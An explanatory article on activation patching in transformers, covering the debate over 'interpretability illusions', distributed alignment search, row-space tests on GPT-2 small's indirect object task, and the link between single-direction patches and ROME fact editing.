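# Checks for whether a patched direction is one a transformer uses

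## Patching a single direction and how it can mislead

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is used to find which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part had on a different input, and observes how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Early work mostly swapped whole components, while more recent work also swaps a single direction within a component to try to find exactly where a model represents one concept.

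Patching a single direction can mislead, though, because the patch itself can activate a normally inactive pathway to the output. The output may then change as the researcher hoped even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the arithmetic but reject the term "illusion". Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, still describe the interpretation as disputed.

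### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at that token's position. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the insides of transformers, describes the architecture as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection and adds its result back through another. After the last block, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

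An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working at the last token gives each earlier token a score and copies information mostly from those with high scores. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix W_in and applies a nonlinear function to produce the layer's hidden activations. It then multiplies those by a down-projection matrix W_out to get back to the stream's size.

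In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position and each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which reach the rest of the model only through the matrix W_out. Because W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, it must send at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Those directions span its null space, and the directions orthogonal to all of them make up its row space. An MLP's hidden state can therefore vary from input to input in at least three quarters of its dimensions without affecting anything downstream.

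### From whole states to single directions

Makelov and colleagues explain activation patching with an example about landmarks. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which component supplies the city. In the source run, the researcher runs the model on that prompt and stores one component's activation. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

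Tanyel and Ayvaz call this version whole-state patching because it replaces the entire state at a site. It requires no training and no choice of direction, but it is coarse, since one component may hold the city, the language of the sentence and much else at once. Researchers patch a direction alone because a good deal of evidence suggests that models store concepts along directions in activation space that need not line up with individual neurons.

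Let act_A be the state at the chosen site in the source run and act_B the state in the base run. Pick a direction v, a vector of length 1. The projections p_A = v·act_A and p_B = v·act_B measure how far each state extends along v. The patch gives the base run the source run's projection and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

act_B(patched) = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

For several directions at once, the patched state is act_B + VVᵀ(act_A − act_B), where the columns of the matrix V are the orthonormal direction vectors. With one direction or several, the patch adds a linear combination of directions that the researcher picked to a state that the model computed. The result may be a state that the model would not produce on any input.

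### Learning the direction from outputs

The formula doesn't specify which v to use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning v with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

DAS starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model, written by the researcher, with named variables between input and output. For any base and source input, this model predicts the output if one variable took its source value while the rest kept their base values. DAS then rotates the network's state with an orthogonal matrix, replaces the first coordinate (or the first few) with the source run's, rotates back, and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the patched outputs match the predictions, while the network's weights stay frozen. When the hypothesis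 needs only one dimension, the first axis of the learned rotation is v. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a later variant that also learns the number of dimensions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They tested whether the network first computes the equality of each pair separately. When they used DAS to locate these two variables, swapping their values gave the predicted output every time. When they used the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search, it did so 60% of the time.

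The training signal comes entirely from outputs, and the loss has no term for whether the network represents the concept along v in ordinary runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz classify DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss as effect-seeking, meaning that the loss keeps falling as the output shifts further toward the target. Any direction with a strong enough effect on the output can therefore achieve a low loss, whatever route that effect takes through the network.

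### The indirect object task and two ways of scoring a patch

Much of the argument concerns one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary". John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. Researchers call a prompt ABB if the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John ... John") and BAB if the subject comes first ("John and Mary ... John").

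GPT-2 small completes about 91% of Makelov and colleagues' test prompts correctly. It gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in about 99%, and the two figures differ because in some prompts another token has a higher logit than both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own prompts.

The task is attractive because researchers had already mapped how the model does it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, two of which matter for patching. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. This signal mostly encodes whether to avoid attending to the first name or the second. The name mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, read the signal, attend to the other name, and copy it to the output. Because the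 signal has two values, a single direction could plausibly hold it.

Makelov and colleagues therefore used DAS to look for a name-order direction. They trained it on several hundred pairs of prompts, half with the same two names in both prompts and half with four different names. For evaluation they patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The correct answer to both prompts is Mary. A successful patch makes the model treat the names as if they were in the other order, so it outputs John, which is wrong for both prompts. The patch therefore cannot succeed by copying the source run's answer.

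One natural score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of patched runs whose output matches the one the causal model predicts. Over all pairs of base input b and source input s drawn from N inputs:

IIA = (1/N²) Σ [patched network's output on (b, s) = causal model's output on (b, s)]

The bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. On IOI, this measures how often the patched model predicts the subject's name. The 2023 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* counts a patch when the model predicts the wrong name. The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) counts a prompt when the indirect object had the higher logit before the patch and the lower one after it.

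Makelov and colleagues prefer a graded score, the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD. Let D be the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Then:

FLDD = 1 − D(patched) / D(unpatched)

An FLDD of 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed. A negative value means the patch made the model more confident of the right name. On the IOI test prompts, D averages about 3.3, which is odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name. A patch with an FLDD of 50% would reduce the odds to about 5 to 1, and the model would still nearly always answer correctly.

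Wu and colleagues object to FLDD because it can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. If a model gave the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowered it to 0.5025, FLDD would be about 50%. But their example starts from an almost even preference, so halving the logit difference changes little. If the model started with odds of 27 to 1 for the right name, halving the difference would be a real shift. Makelov and colleagues add that patching one site should rarely flip the answer alone, because four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it. That seems a fair defence of reporting FLDD, though a high FLDD with an IIA near zero is still weaker evidence than a patch that changes the model's answer.

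### Two properties from two unrelated directions

A patch along v can change the output as intended only if the source and base states differ along v and moving the state along v can change the output. If the states don't differ along v, then p_A ≈ p_B and the patch adds almost nothing. If moving along v can't change the output, for example because W_out sends v to zero, then the MLP's output after the patch is W_out·act_B + (p_A − p_B)W_out·v, which equals the unpatched output W_out·act_B.

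A successful patch along v does not prove that v carries the concept, because v can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose the two inputs' activations differ along a unit vector d that no later weight reads. They have the same value along a second unit vector m, which is orthogonal to d and can affect the output. A patch along the equal mix v = (d + m)/√2 can then change the output, because the activations differ along v due to d, and changing them along v also changes them along m.

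The projections of the two states on m are equal, so they cancel, and the difference in projection comes from d alone:

p_A − p_B = (d·act_A − d·act_B)/√2

The patch adds this amount times v, and v points half towards m. In an MLP, where W_out·d = 0, the layer's output changes by

½ (d·act_A − d·act_B) W_out·m

This change gets its size from d and its effect from m. Patching along d alone has no effect because W_out removes the change, and patching along m alone produces no change. Equal weights give the largest effect. If v leans at an angle α from d towards m, the change along m is proportional to cos α · sin α, which Makelov and colleagues prove peaks at 45 degrees. An optimiser that maximises the effect of such a pair will therefore tend towards an even mix.

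The two ingredients are called disconnected and dormant. M(x) is the model's output on input x, U is a direction or subspace at some site, and M[U←u](x) is the output when a patch sets the state's projection on U to u.

- U is **disconnected** if M[U←u](x) = M(x) for every value u in U. No setting of it, natural or invented, affects the output.
- U is **dormant** if M[U←u_y](x) ≈ M(x) with high probability when x and y are both drawn from the data and u_y is the projection that y produces, while some other value u would change the output substantially.

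A disconnected direction is defined without reference to data, and for an MLP it can be identified from the weights alone. Dormancy, however, depends on the distribution of inputs and on how close "≈" has to be, so a direction that is dormant on IOI prompts may be active on other text. In real models dormancy is also a matter of degree, which complicates several of the checks.

Both kinds of direction should be easy to find in a transformer. Makelov and colleagues imagine an MLP that plays no part in a task but sits between two components that do, one that writes a concept into the residual stream and a later one that reads it. The MLP takes the residual stream as input, so its hidden activations vary with the concept, and much of that variation can lie in the large null space of W_out, which gives d. In practice W_out also has full rank, so some hidden direction would write exactly what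 the later component reads if anything activated it, which gives m. The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small is such an MLP. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and has no significant role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, but DAS still found a direction there with an FLDD of 46.7%.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues reduce the whole effect to a network small enough to work by hand. It takes one number x, multiplies it by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines those with the output weights (0, 2, 1):

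x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input, x, to its output. The first hidden unit holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second has an output weight of 2, but its value is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. The third holds x and passes it to the output.

Wu and colleagues use a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The base state is (1, 0, 1) with output 1, and the source state is (5, 0, 5) with output 5. A patch that transfers the input's value from the source run to the base run should change the base run's output from 1 to 5.

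Patching the third unit does this, as expected, since the state becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. We can also patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the first two units. The source projection is 5/√2 and the base projection is 1/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by v gives (2, 2, 0), which we add to the base state to get (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, because 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

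| What the patch replaces | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| first and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The last two rows are surprising because patching the whole plane of the first two units has no effect on the output, yet patching only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies in that plane, has the full effect. Patching the plane sets the first unit to its source value of 5 and the second to its source value of 0. Patching the single direction gives the first unit only half of the change and adds the other half to the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run and is now 2. The third unit, which normally carries the answer, still has its old value of 1.

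DAS could not distinguish the two successful patches either. For any unit vector v = (a, b, c), the patched output is x + (a + c)(2b + c)(x′ − x), where x is the base input and x′ the source input. The patch therefore works perfectly for every pair of inputs whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1. The third unit and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both meet this condition, as does every direction on a continuous curve between them, so all of them have an IIA of 100%. A search based only on outputs could stop anywhere on that curve.

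### What it means for a model to use a direction

Here, a model uses a direction when its unpatched runs carry the information along that direction and later parts of the model read it from there. Only the third unit meets both conditions. The first unit carries x, but nothing reads it, and the second carries no information in unpatched runs, although a later part reads from it.

The mixed direction is harder to dismiss because it passes both tests when they are applied separately. Its projection, x/√2, is proportional to the input, and pushing the state along it changes the output. But the projection varies only because of the first unit, and the push affects the output only through the second. In an unpatched run, those two units together contribute 0·x + 2·0 = 0 to the output. The conclusion that the network doesn't use this direction depends on treating the three units as the natural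 axes, since Makelov and colleagues themselves show that after a rotation of the hidden layer, the mixed direction takes over the third unit's role.

A high IIA or FLDD is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a direction, and researchers have proposed further checks. These include keeping only the part of the direction that downstream weights read, measuring how activations vary along it in unpatched runs, patching the whole state for comparison, and repeating the test on new prompts and with random weights. Another check compares the direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary.

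## Keeping only the part that downstream weights read

A patch that relies on a disconnected direction should stop working once we remove that direction. This is easy to test in an MLP, because the weights alone determine which hidden directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part that W_out maps to zero and a part that W_out reads. They then patch along only the second part and compare the effect with that of the original patch.

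### The procedure

Let v be a direction of length 1 in the hidden activations of an MLP, and suppose that patching along v changes the output as the researcher hoped. The test has four steps:

1. Project v onto the row space of W_out to get v_row, and subtract to get v_null = v − v_row. In matrix form, v_row = W_out⁺W_out v, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out.
2. Rescale v_row to length 1, because the patching formula assumes a unit vector.
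3. Patch along the rescaled v_row, using the same pairs of prompts and the same score as for v.
4. Patch along v_null as well. The effect has to be zero, so anything else points to a bug.

If the patch along v_row works about as well as the original, that is evidence against the illusion. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch depended on variation that does not affect the model in ordinary runs. The conference version by Makelov and colleagues uses the criterion that the effect is "significantly diminished" but gives no threshold, so a researcher still has to decide how large a drop is too large.

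### The cross term

A little algebra shows where a lost effect came from. Let Δ = act_A − act_B be the difference between the source and base states. Patching along v adds (v·Δ)v to the base state, so the MLP's output changes by (v·Δ)W_out v. Wu and colleagues substitute v_null + v_row for v in both places and multiply out, which gives four terms. Two of them contain W_out v_null and are therefore zero. That leaves:

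change in output = (v_null·Δ) W_out v_row + (v_row·Δ) W_out v_row

The term with v_row·Δ is what the row-space part contributes by itself. The term with v_null·Δ is a cross term. Its size depends on how far the two states differ along v_null, but it moves the output along W_out v_row. This doesn't happen in an unpatched run, where going from the base input to the source input changes the MLP's output by W_out Δ, and W_out maps any difference along v_null to zero.

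For the equal mix of a disconnected direction d and a dormant direction m, v_row·Δ is zero and the cross term is the whole effect. A learned direction in a real model can have both terms, and the test gives an idea of how large each one is. Patching along the rescaled v_row changes the output by (v_row·Δ) W_out v_row / ‖v_row‖², where ‖v_row‖ is the length before rescaling. Dividing this by the effect of the full patch gives the share of the effect that survives:

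share kept = (v_row·Δ) / (v·Δ) × 1/‖v_row‖²

A perfectly dormant v_row gives a share of 0. If v points exactly along Δ, the actual difference between the two states, then v_row·Δ equals ‖v_row‖² times v·Δ, and the share kept is 100%, however much of v lies in the null space. Without the rescaling, the same direction would keep only a fraction ‖v_row‖² of its effect and would do badly on the test just because it has a null-space part. This is why the rescaling step matters in the dispute below.

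The formula describes the MLP's output. Later layers are nonlinear, so the FLDD at the end of the model follows the formula only roughly.

### The size of the null space and what varies in it

The null space of W_out in GPT-2 small has at least 2,304 dimensions. To check whether it might be much larger, Makelov and colleagues computed the 100 smallest singular values of the MLP weight matrices in all 12 layers. Each singular value of zero would add a dimension to a matrix's null space. Nearly all were well above zero, so the matrices are effectively full rank.

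A random unit vector in the MLP's hidden space therefore has, on average, three quarters of its squared length in the null space. That corresponds to a null-space part of length about 0.87 and a row-space part of length 0.5. So almost any direction a researcher might pick has a large null-space part, which is a concern only to the extent that the patch's effect depends on it.

For the cross term to produce a useful effect, the null-space part must also vary with the concept, so information about the concept would have to survive the MLP's nonlinearity. To check whether it does, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and sampled groups of four activations. They took the difference within each of two pairs and computed the dot product of the two differences, first before the nonlinearity and then after the nonlinearity and a projection onto the null space. A linear fit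 predicted the later dot products from the earlier ones with an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except layer 0. They also prove that if the relationship were exact, any two groups of inputs that a flat boundary can separate before the nonlinearity could still be separated by one in the null space.

The relationship is only approximate, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the real model. But the relationship still makes it likely that a concept present in the residual stream will show up in the null space of the next MLP, whether or not that MLP is involved in the task.

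### The layer 8 direction on indirect object identification

The main real example is the direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues patched it at the last token in test prompts whose template, names, objects and places did not appear in training.

| What the patch replaces in the layer 8 MLP | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
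| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| learned 100-dimensional subspace | 62% | 13% |
| the same subspace with null-space and row-space parts separated | 17% | 2% |

Removing the null-space part cuts the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%, so about 29% of the effect remains. Before rescaling, the row-space part has length of about 0.75 and the null-space part about 0.65. Both are close to the 0.71 that an equal mix would give, as expected from the argument about optimal patches.

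If we treat the later layers as roughly linear, the formula for the share kept gives a rough estimate of how much the patch depends on the cross term. A share of 0.29 and a squared length of 0.56 imply that v_row accounts for only about 16% of the difference in projection between the source and base states. The remaining 84% comes from v_null, which W_out maps to zero.

Lange, Makelov and Nanda had reported a similar drop before the paper, in a 2023 blog post, *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching of Arbitrary Subspaces*. Using the row-space part alone weakened the patch by a factor of about 3.3. They also patched the null-space and row-space parts together, as a plane with two separate directions, and lost the effect again. The plane contains the original direction, but patching it replaces each part with its own source value, so the difference along v_null no longer affects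 the change along v_row. This removes the cross term, and the MLP's output changes by exactly as much as it does for the rescaled v_row alone. Likewise, patching the plane of the first two units in the three-unit network did nothing.

There is also direct evidence that the cross term affects the rest of the model. Lange and colleagues multiplied the learned direction by W_out and compared the result with a name-order direction that DAS had found in the residual stream after layer 8. The cosine similarity was 0.52, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors of the same dimension. The patch therefore pushes the residual stream along a direction that the name mover heads respond to. Makelov and colleagues found that in unpatched runs, the MLP's output along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends on the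 order strongly and with the opposite sign.

If the MLP encoded name order in a larger subspace, a test on a single direction could miss it. Makelov and colleagues therefore trained DAS to find a 100-dimensional subspace of the same MLP, which raised the FLDD to 62%. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by all the parts. This larger subspace contains the original one, yet the FLDD fell to 17%. Most of the original effect still came from cross terms, so the extra 99 dimensions had not given the MLP a more legitimate way to affect the answer.

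### Whether the effect is large enough to need explaining

Wu and colleagues doubt that there is much here to explain. They repeated the search with 200 training pairs and got nearly the same result, an IIA of 4% at the layer 8 MLP, with 2% in the layers on either side and almost nothing elsewhere. The 4% is far below both the model's accuracy on the task and the IIAs of around 85% they saw in their own work on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model. They therefore interpret it as a failure to find any relevant structure. On this view, DAS worked properly, and the score was low because the MLP doesn't carry name order.

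Makelov and colleagues reply, as they do for FLDD in general, that patching one site should rarely flip the answer. They add that three components as strong as this direction would reliably change the prediction.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this reply better than they seem to acknowledge. They trained a DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head had an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the name-order signal. Even together, heads 6 and 10 had an IIA below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. They may well be right, but if so, a component can take part in the computation and still have an IIA of zero. An IIA of 4% is then weak evidence that a component plays no part, and a researcher who wants to study single components needs a graded score such as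 FLDD.

Both groups believe that the layer 8 MLP does not carry the name-order signal, but they disagree about whether a researcher would have been misled. A researcher who reports only IIA would probably have discarded this direction without further testing, while one who ranks components by FLDD could have added the MLP to the circuit by mistake. The row-space test protects against that mistake, so its value at this site depends on how the researcher scores patches.

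A strict score is not enough in general to show that a transformer uses a patched direction. The mixed direction in the three-unit network has an IIA of 100%, and experiments on factual recall show that patches can also change the final answer in real models.

### Changing a recalled fact

Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, and CounterFact, a dataset of simple statements about the world. They formed 40 pairs across 8 relations from facts that the model recalls correctly. The two facts in a pair share a relation, such as the city where a landmark stands. The patch copies the component of an MLP's hidden state along one direction from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other. If it works, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

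For each pair and layer, they trained a direction to raise the logit of the new answer relative to the old one. Learning a full rotation matrix, as DAS normally does, was too computationally demanding at this size, so they optimised a single vector and reset its length to 1 after every step.

Patching along the learned directions often changed the fact across a wide range of layers. Patching along only the row-space part had almost no effect, and neither did patching the whole MLP. The result is cleaner than on IOI, where the row-space part kept more than a quarter of the effect.

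The conference version by Makelov and colleagues also reports that the difference between the two subjects' activations has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the learned direction. From this they infer a similarity of about 0.4 with the row-space part, which is better understood as an upper bound. The two parts are orthogonal, so if one cosine is 0.9, the other can be at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The near-total loss of effect suggests that the real value is lower.

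These experiments trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer. The row-space result still holds for the directions found, but it is less clear how often researchers would find such directions with a larger training set.

### The link to rank-one editing

Patches of this kind are closely related to a method for editing facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), makes a permanent change to one MLP's down-projection so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. It is a rank-one edit, meaning that it adds the product of one column vector and one row vector:

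W_out′ = W_out + abᵀ

For any hidden state x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the MLP's output. The vector b determines which inputs trigger the edit, and a determines what the edit adds. ROME chooses them so that the subject's typical hidden state k produces a target output t, which requires a = t − W_out k and b·k = 1. Among the vectors b with b·k = 1, ROME uses the one that changes the output least, on average, for other inputs.

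A one-direction patch has much the same form. Applied to a hidden state x, it adds (v·act_A − v·x)W_out v, which is also a fixed vector scaled by a number that depends on x.

Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit. If a = (v·Δ)W_out v and b is any vector for which b·act_B = 1, the edit adds a on the base state, exactly as the patch does. The two could still lead to different answers because a patch acts on one token while an edit acts on every token. But when they compared the two on the GPT-2 XL facts, the logit differences and success rates were nearly the same.

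This half of the equivalence holds whether or not the patch is illusory. A rank-one edit can produce any output change for a single hidden state, so a patch along a direction the model uses would also have a matching edit.

The other half starts from an edit and looks for a patch. An exact match isn't practical, because v has length 1 while a and b can have any length. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a looser operation that replaces x with x − (v·x)v and lets v have any length. The v that best imitates a given ROME edit has the form

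v = αW_out⁺a + u, with u in the null space of W_out

The term αW_out⁺a lies in the row space and moves the MLP's output along a. The vector u has no effect on the output by itself, so the optimiser can choose it to make v·x track b·x. As a result, u detects the subject and the row-space term produces the new answer. An illusory patch splits these two roles in the same way.

In layers 20 to 35, the imitation came very close to ROME. Makelov and colleagues compared the two partly by rewrite score, which measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an intervention achieves:

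rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

With u removed, every rewrite score was below 0.001. This result partly follows from how the edit is constructed, because the edit's output vector a already fixes everything about the row-space part except its length, so u is the only part the optimiser can fit to the subject.

The connection helps explain why ROME can successfully edit a fact even in layers where tracing methods find no sign that the model stores it, as Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the equivalence is right, the edit needs only a hidden state that differs from subject to subject and a W_out that can write the new answer, and many MLPs between the subject's representation and the output have both.

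ROME can still be a good editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model and may open a new pathway if that gives the right answer. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the old fact. Makelov and colleagues scored the edits only by rewrite score and by how much they disturbed the MLP's output in general. They did not check whether related facts changed along with the edited one.

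### A faithful direction that fails the test

In their strongest objection, Wu and colleagues show that the row-space test counts against the third unit of the three-unit network, even though the network plainly uses that unit.

The network has one output, so its row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and everything at right angles to that line is null space. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), is not on the line. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). For the same inputs as before, 1 and 5, the states differ by Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching along the row-space part without rescaling changes the output by

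(v_row·Δ)(w·v_row) = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

where w is the vector of output weights. The full patch changes the output by 4, so the third unit keeps only 20% of its effect. The other 80% is a cross term.

For the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the same calculation gives a row-space part of (√2/5)(0, 2, 1), or about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and an output change of 1.13 × 1.41 = 1.6. This illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the faithful one. Without rescaling, the test therefore rejects a good direction and also ranks the illusory one above it.

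Rescaling the patch brings both shares to 100%. The formula divides by the squared length of the row-space part, and those squared lengths, 0.2 and 0.4, equal the shares that remained without rescaling.

| Direction | Output after full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| third unit | 5 | 1.8 (20% kept) | 5 (100% kept) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 (40% kept) | 5 (100% kept) |

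In a footnote, Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales both parts, and they argue that this would make the apparent illusion even larger because both parts are shorter than 1. The calculation shows the opposite, because dividing a short vector by its length makes it longer, which strengthens the row-space patch and closes the gap with the full patch. Wu and colleagues' counterexample works against the test as they define it in their equations, but not against the version they say the code uses.

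That doesn't rescue the test on this network, because the rescaled version passes the illusory direction as well.

### Why the number of outputs matters

With a single output, the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The row-space part of any direction lies on that line, so rescaling it always gives (0, 2, 1)/√5 or its negative, which produces the same patch. The test therefore no longer depends on the direction being tested. It also always gives the full effect, because the output depends on the hidden state only through its projection on that line. Patching the projection changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

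The test can separate the two directions if we add a second output that reads only the third unit, with weights (0, 0, 1), and keep scoring patches by the original output. The row space is then the plane of the second and third units, and the null space shrinks to the first unit. The third unit lies in the row space, so it keeps 100% of its effect. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps none of its effect, because its row-space part lies along the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run. Both results hold with or without rescaling.

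In GPT-2 small, the row space of W_out has 768 dimensions, so two hidden directions can have quite different row-space parts, and the states may vary along one of them and hardly at all along the other. The test requires this. It also makes the 29% that survived for the layer 8 direction informative, since a direction that matched the natural difference between the states would have kept 100% at the MLP's output.

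Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds. They argue that a network's activations will generally vary in null directions too, because nothing about the network prevents it. DAS can use any of this variation that follows the concept. Even when an MLP contributes to the task, DAS could tilt the learned direction into the null space to get a larger effect. A drop after removing the null-space part therefore shows that the original score was inflated, but not that the MLP contributes nothing. The effect of the row-space part alone is more relevant to whether the MLP contributes. At layer 8 that effect is 13.5%, which is small but not zero, though patching the whole MLP has an effect in the opposite direction, −8%.

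The test also requires the downstream weights to have a null space. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that every later component maps to zero, so to test a direction there, they had to choose which later weights to include.

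## A direction that passes in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on the residual stream at the last token, right after layer 8, and found a name-order direction that they consider faithful to the model's computation. To support that claim they needed something like the row-space test, but the residual stream has no obvious row space.

Too many components read the stream for the row-space test to rule out any direction. Each attention head in GPT-2 small reads 64 directions through its query matrix, which helps determine which tokens the head attends to. Layers 9 to 11 have 36 heads, so their queries alone could read up to 2,304 directions, but the stream has only 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues checked the weights and found that the later query matrices together span the whole stream. When all of them are included, every direction lies entirely in the row space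 and therefore passes the test.

### A row space built from three heads

They therefore looked only at the directions read by the heads that matter for this task. Wang and colleagues had traced most of the copying to three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10. Stacking the query matrices of those three heads gives a 192 × 768 matrix, with a 192-dimensional row space and a 576-dimensional null space. The test then works as it does for an MLP. The row-space part of a random unit vector has length about √(192/768) = 1/2, the same as in the MLP test, so neither test is easier to pass by chance.

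A change along the null space of W_out has no effect on later components, but a change along the null space of these queries is only guaranteed to have no direct effect on three heads. Other heads and MLPs may still respond to it, so the null-space patch can have a nonzero effect, and any such effect must come through those other components.

The test also requires already knowing which heads read the direction. A researcher who stacked the wrong heads could reject a good direction, because much of it might fall in those heads' null space. Even with the right heads, the 192 dimensions only roughly approximate what the heads read to choose a name. *Beyond Components* (2025) examined heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) and found that each combines several independent functions along separate directions. The name movers can read a direction that lies in the 192-dimensional space,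 but they might use it for something other than choosing a name.

### Two ways to find the direction

To get closer to what the heads read for this task, Makelov and colleagues computed a second direction without patching. For each prompt and each of the three heads, they computed the gradient, with respect to the residual stream, of the difference between the head's attention scores on the first and second name. They then averaged the gradients over prompts and heads and scaled the result to length 1. This direction shifts attention between the two names the most per unit of change.

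A gradient normally describes a function only near one point, but this one should hold more widely because the path from the residual stream to an attention score is close to linear. The path is a layer normalisation followed by matrix multiplication, and the normalisation divides by a scale that varies little between prompts. A similar direction, derived from the heads' keys and the pseudoinverse of the query matrix, gave broadly the same results.

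| Patch in the residual stream after layer 8 | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| its null-space part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The learned direction keeps about 91% of its FLDD in the restricted space, while the failing direction in the layer 8 MLP keeps 29%. The row-space part of the learned direction has length 0.91, and that of the gradient direction has length 0.98. The cosine similarity between the learned and gradient directions is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

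The 0.98 and the small drop from 111.5% to 106.5% are less informative than the other figures, because they mostly confirm that the calculation worked. An attention score is the dot product of a key and a query, so its gradient with respect to the residual stream is, apart from the normalisation, a combination of the rows of the query matrix. The gradient for the two name movers in layer 9 therefore has to lie almost entirely in that matrix's row space.

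The learned direction is a real test because DAS used only the model's outputs and could have put the direction anywhere in the 768 dimensions. It still ended up close to a direction computed from attention scores alone. I would give the 0.78 more weight than the 0.91 because it concerns the specific choice between two names, unlike the 192-dimensional space.

The formula used for the MLP also gives a rough estimate of how much this patch still depends on the null space. A share kept of 0.91 and a squared length of 0.83 imply that the row-space part supplies about 75% of the difference in projection between the two runs, compared with about 16% for the MLP direction. The estimate assumes that the later layers are linear and that only the three heads read the direction. The 13.9% for the null-space part shows that the second assumption is not quite right.

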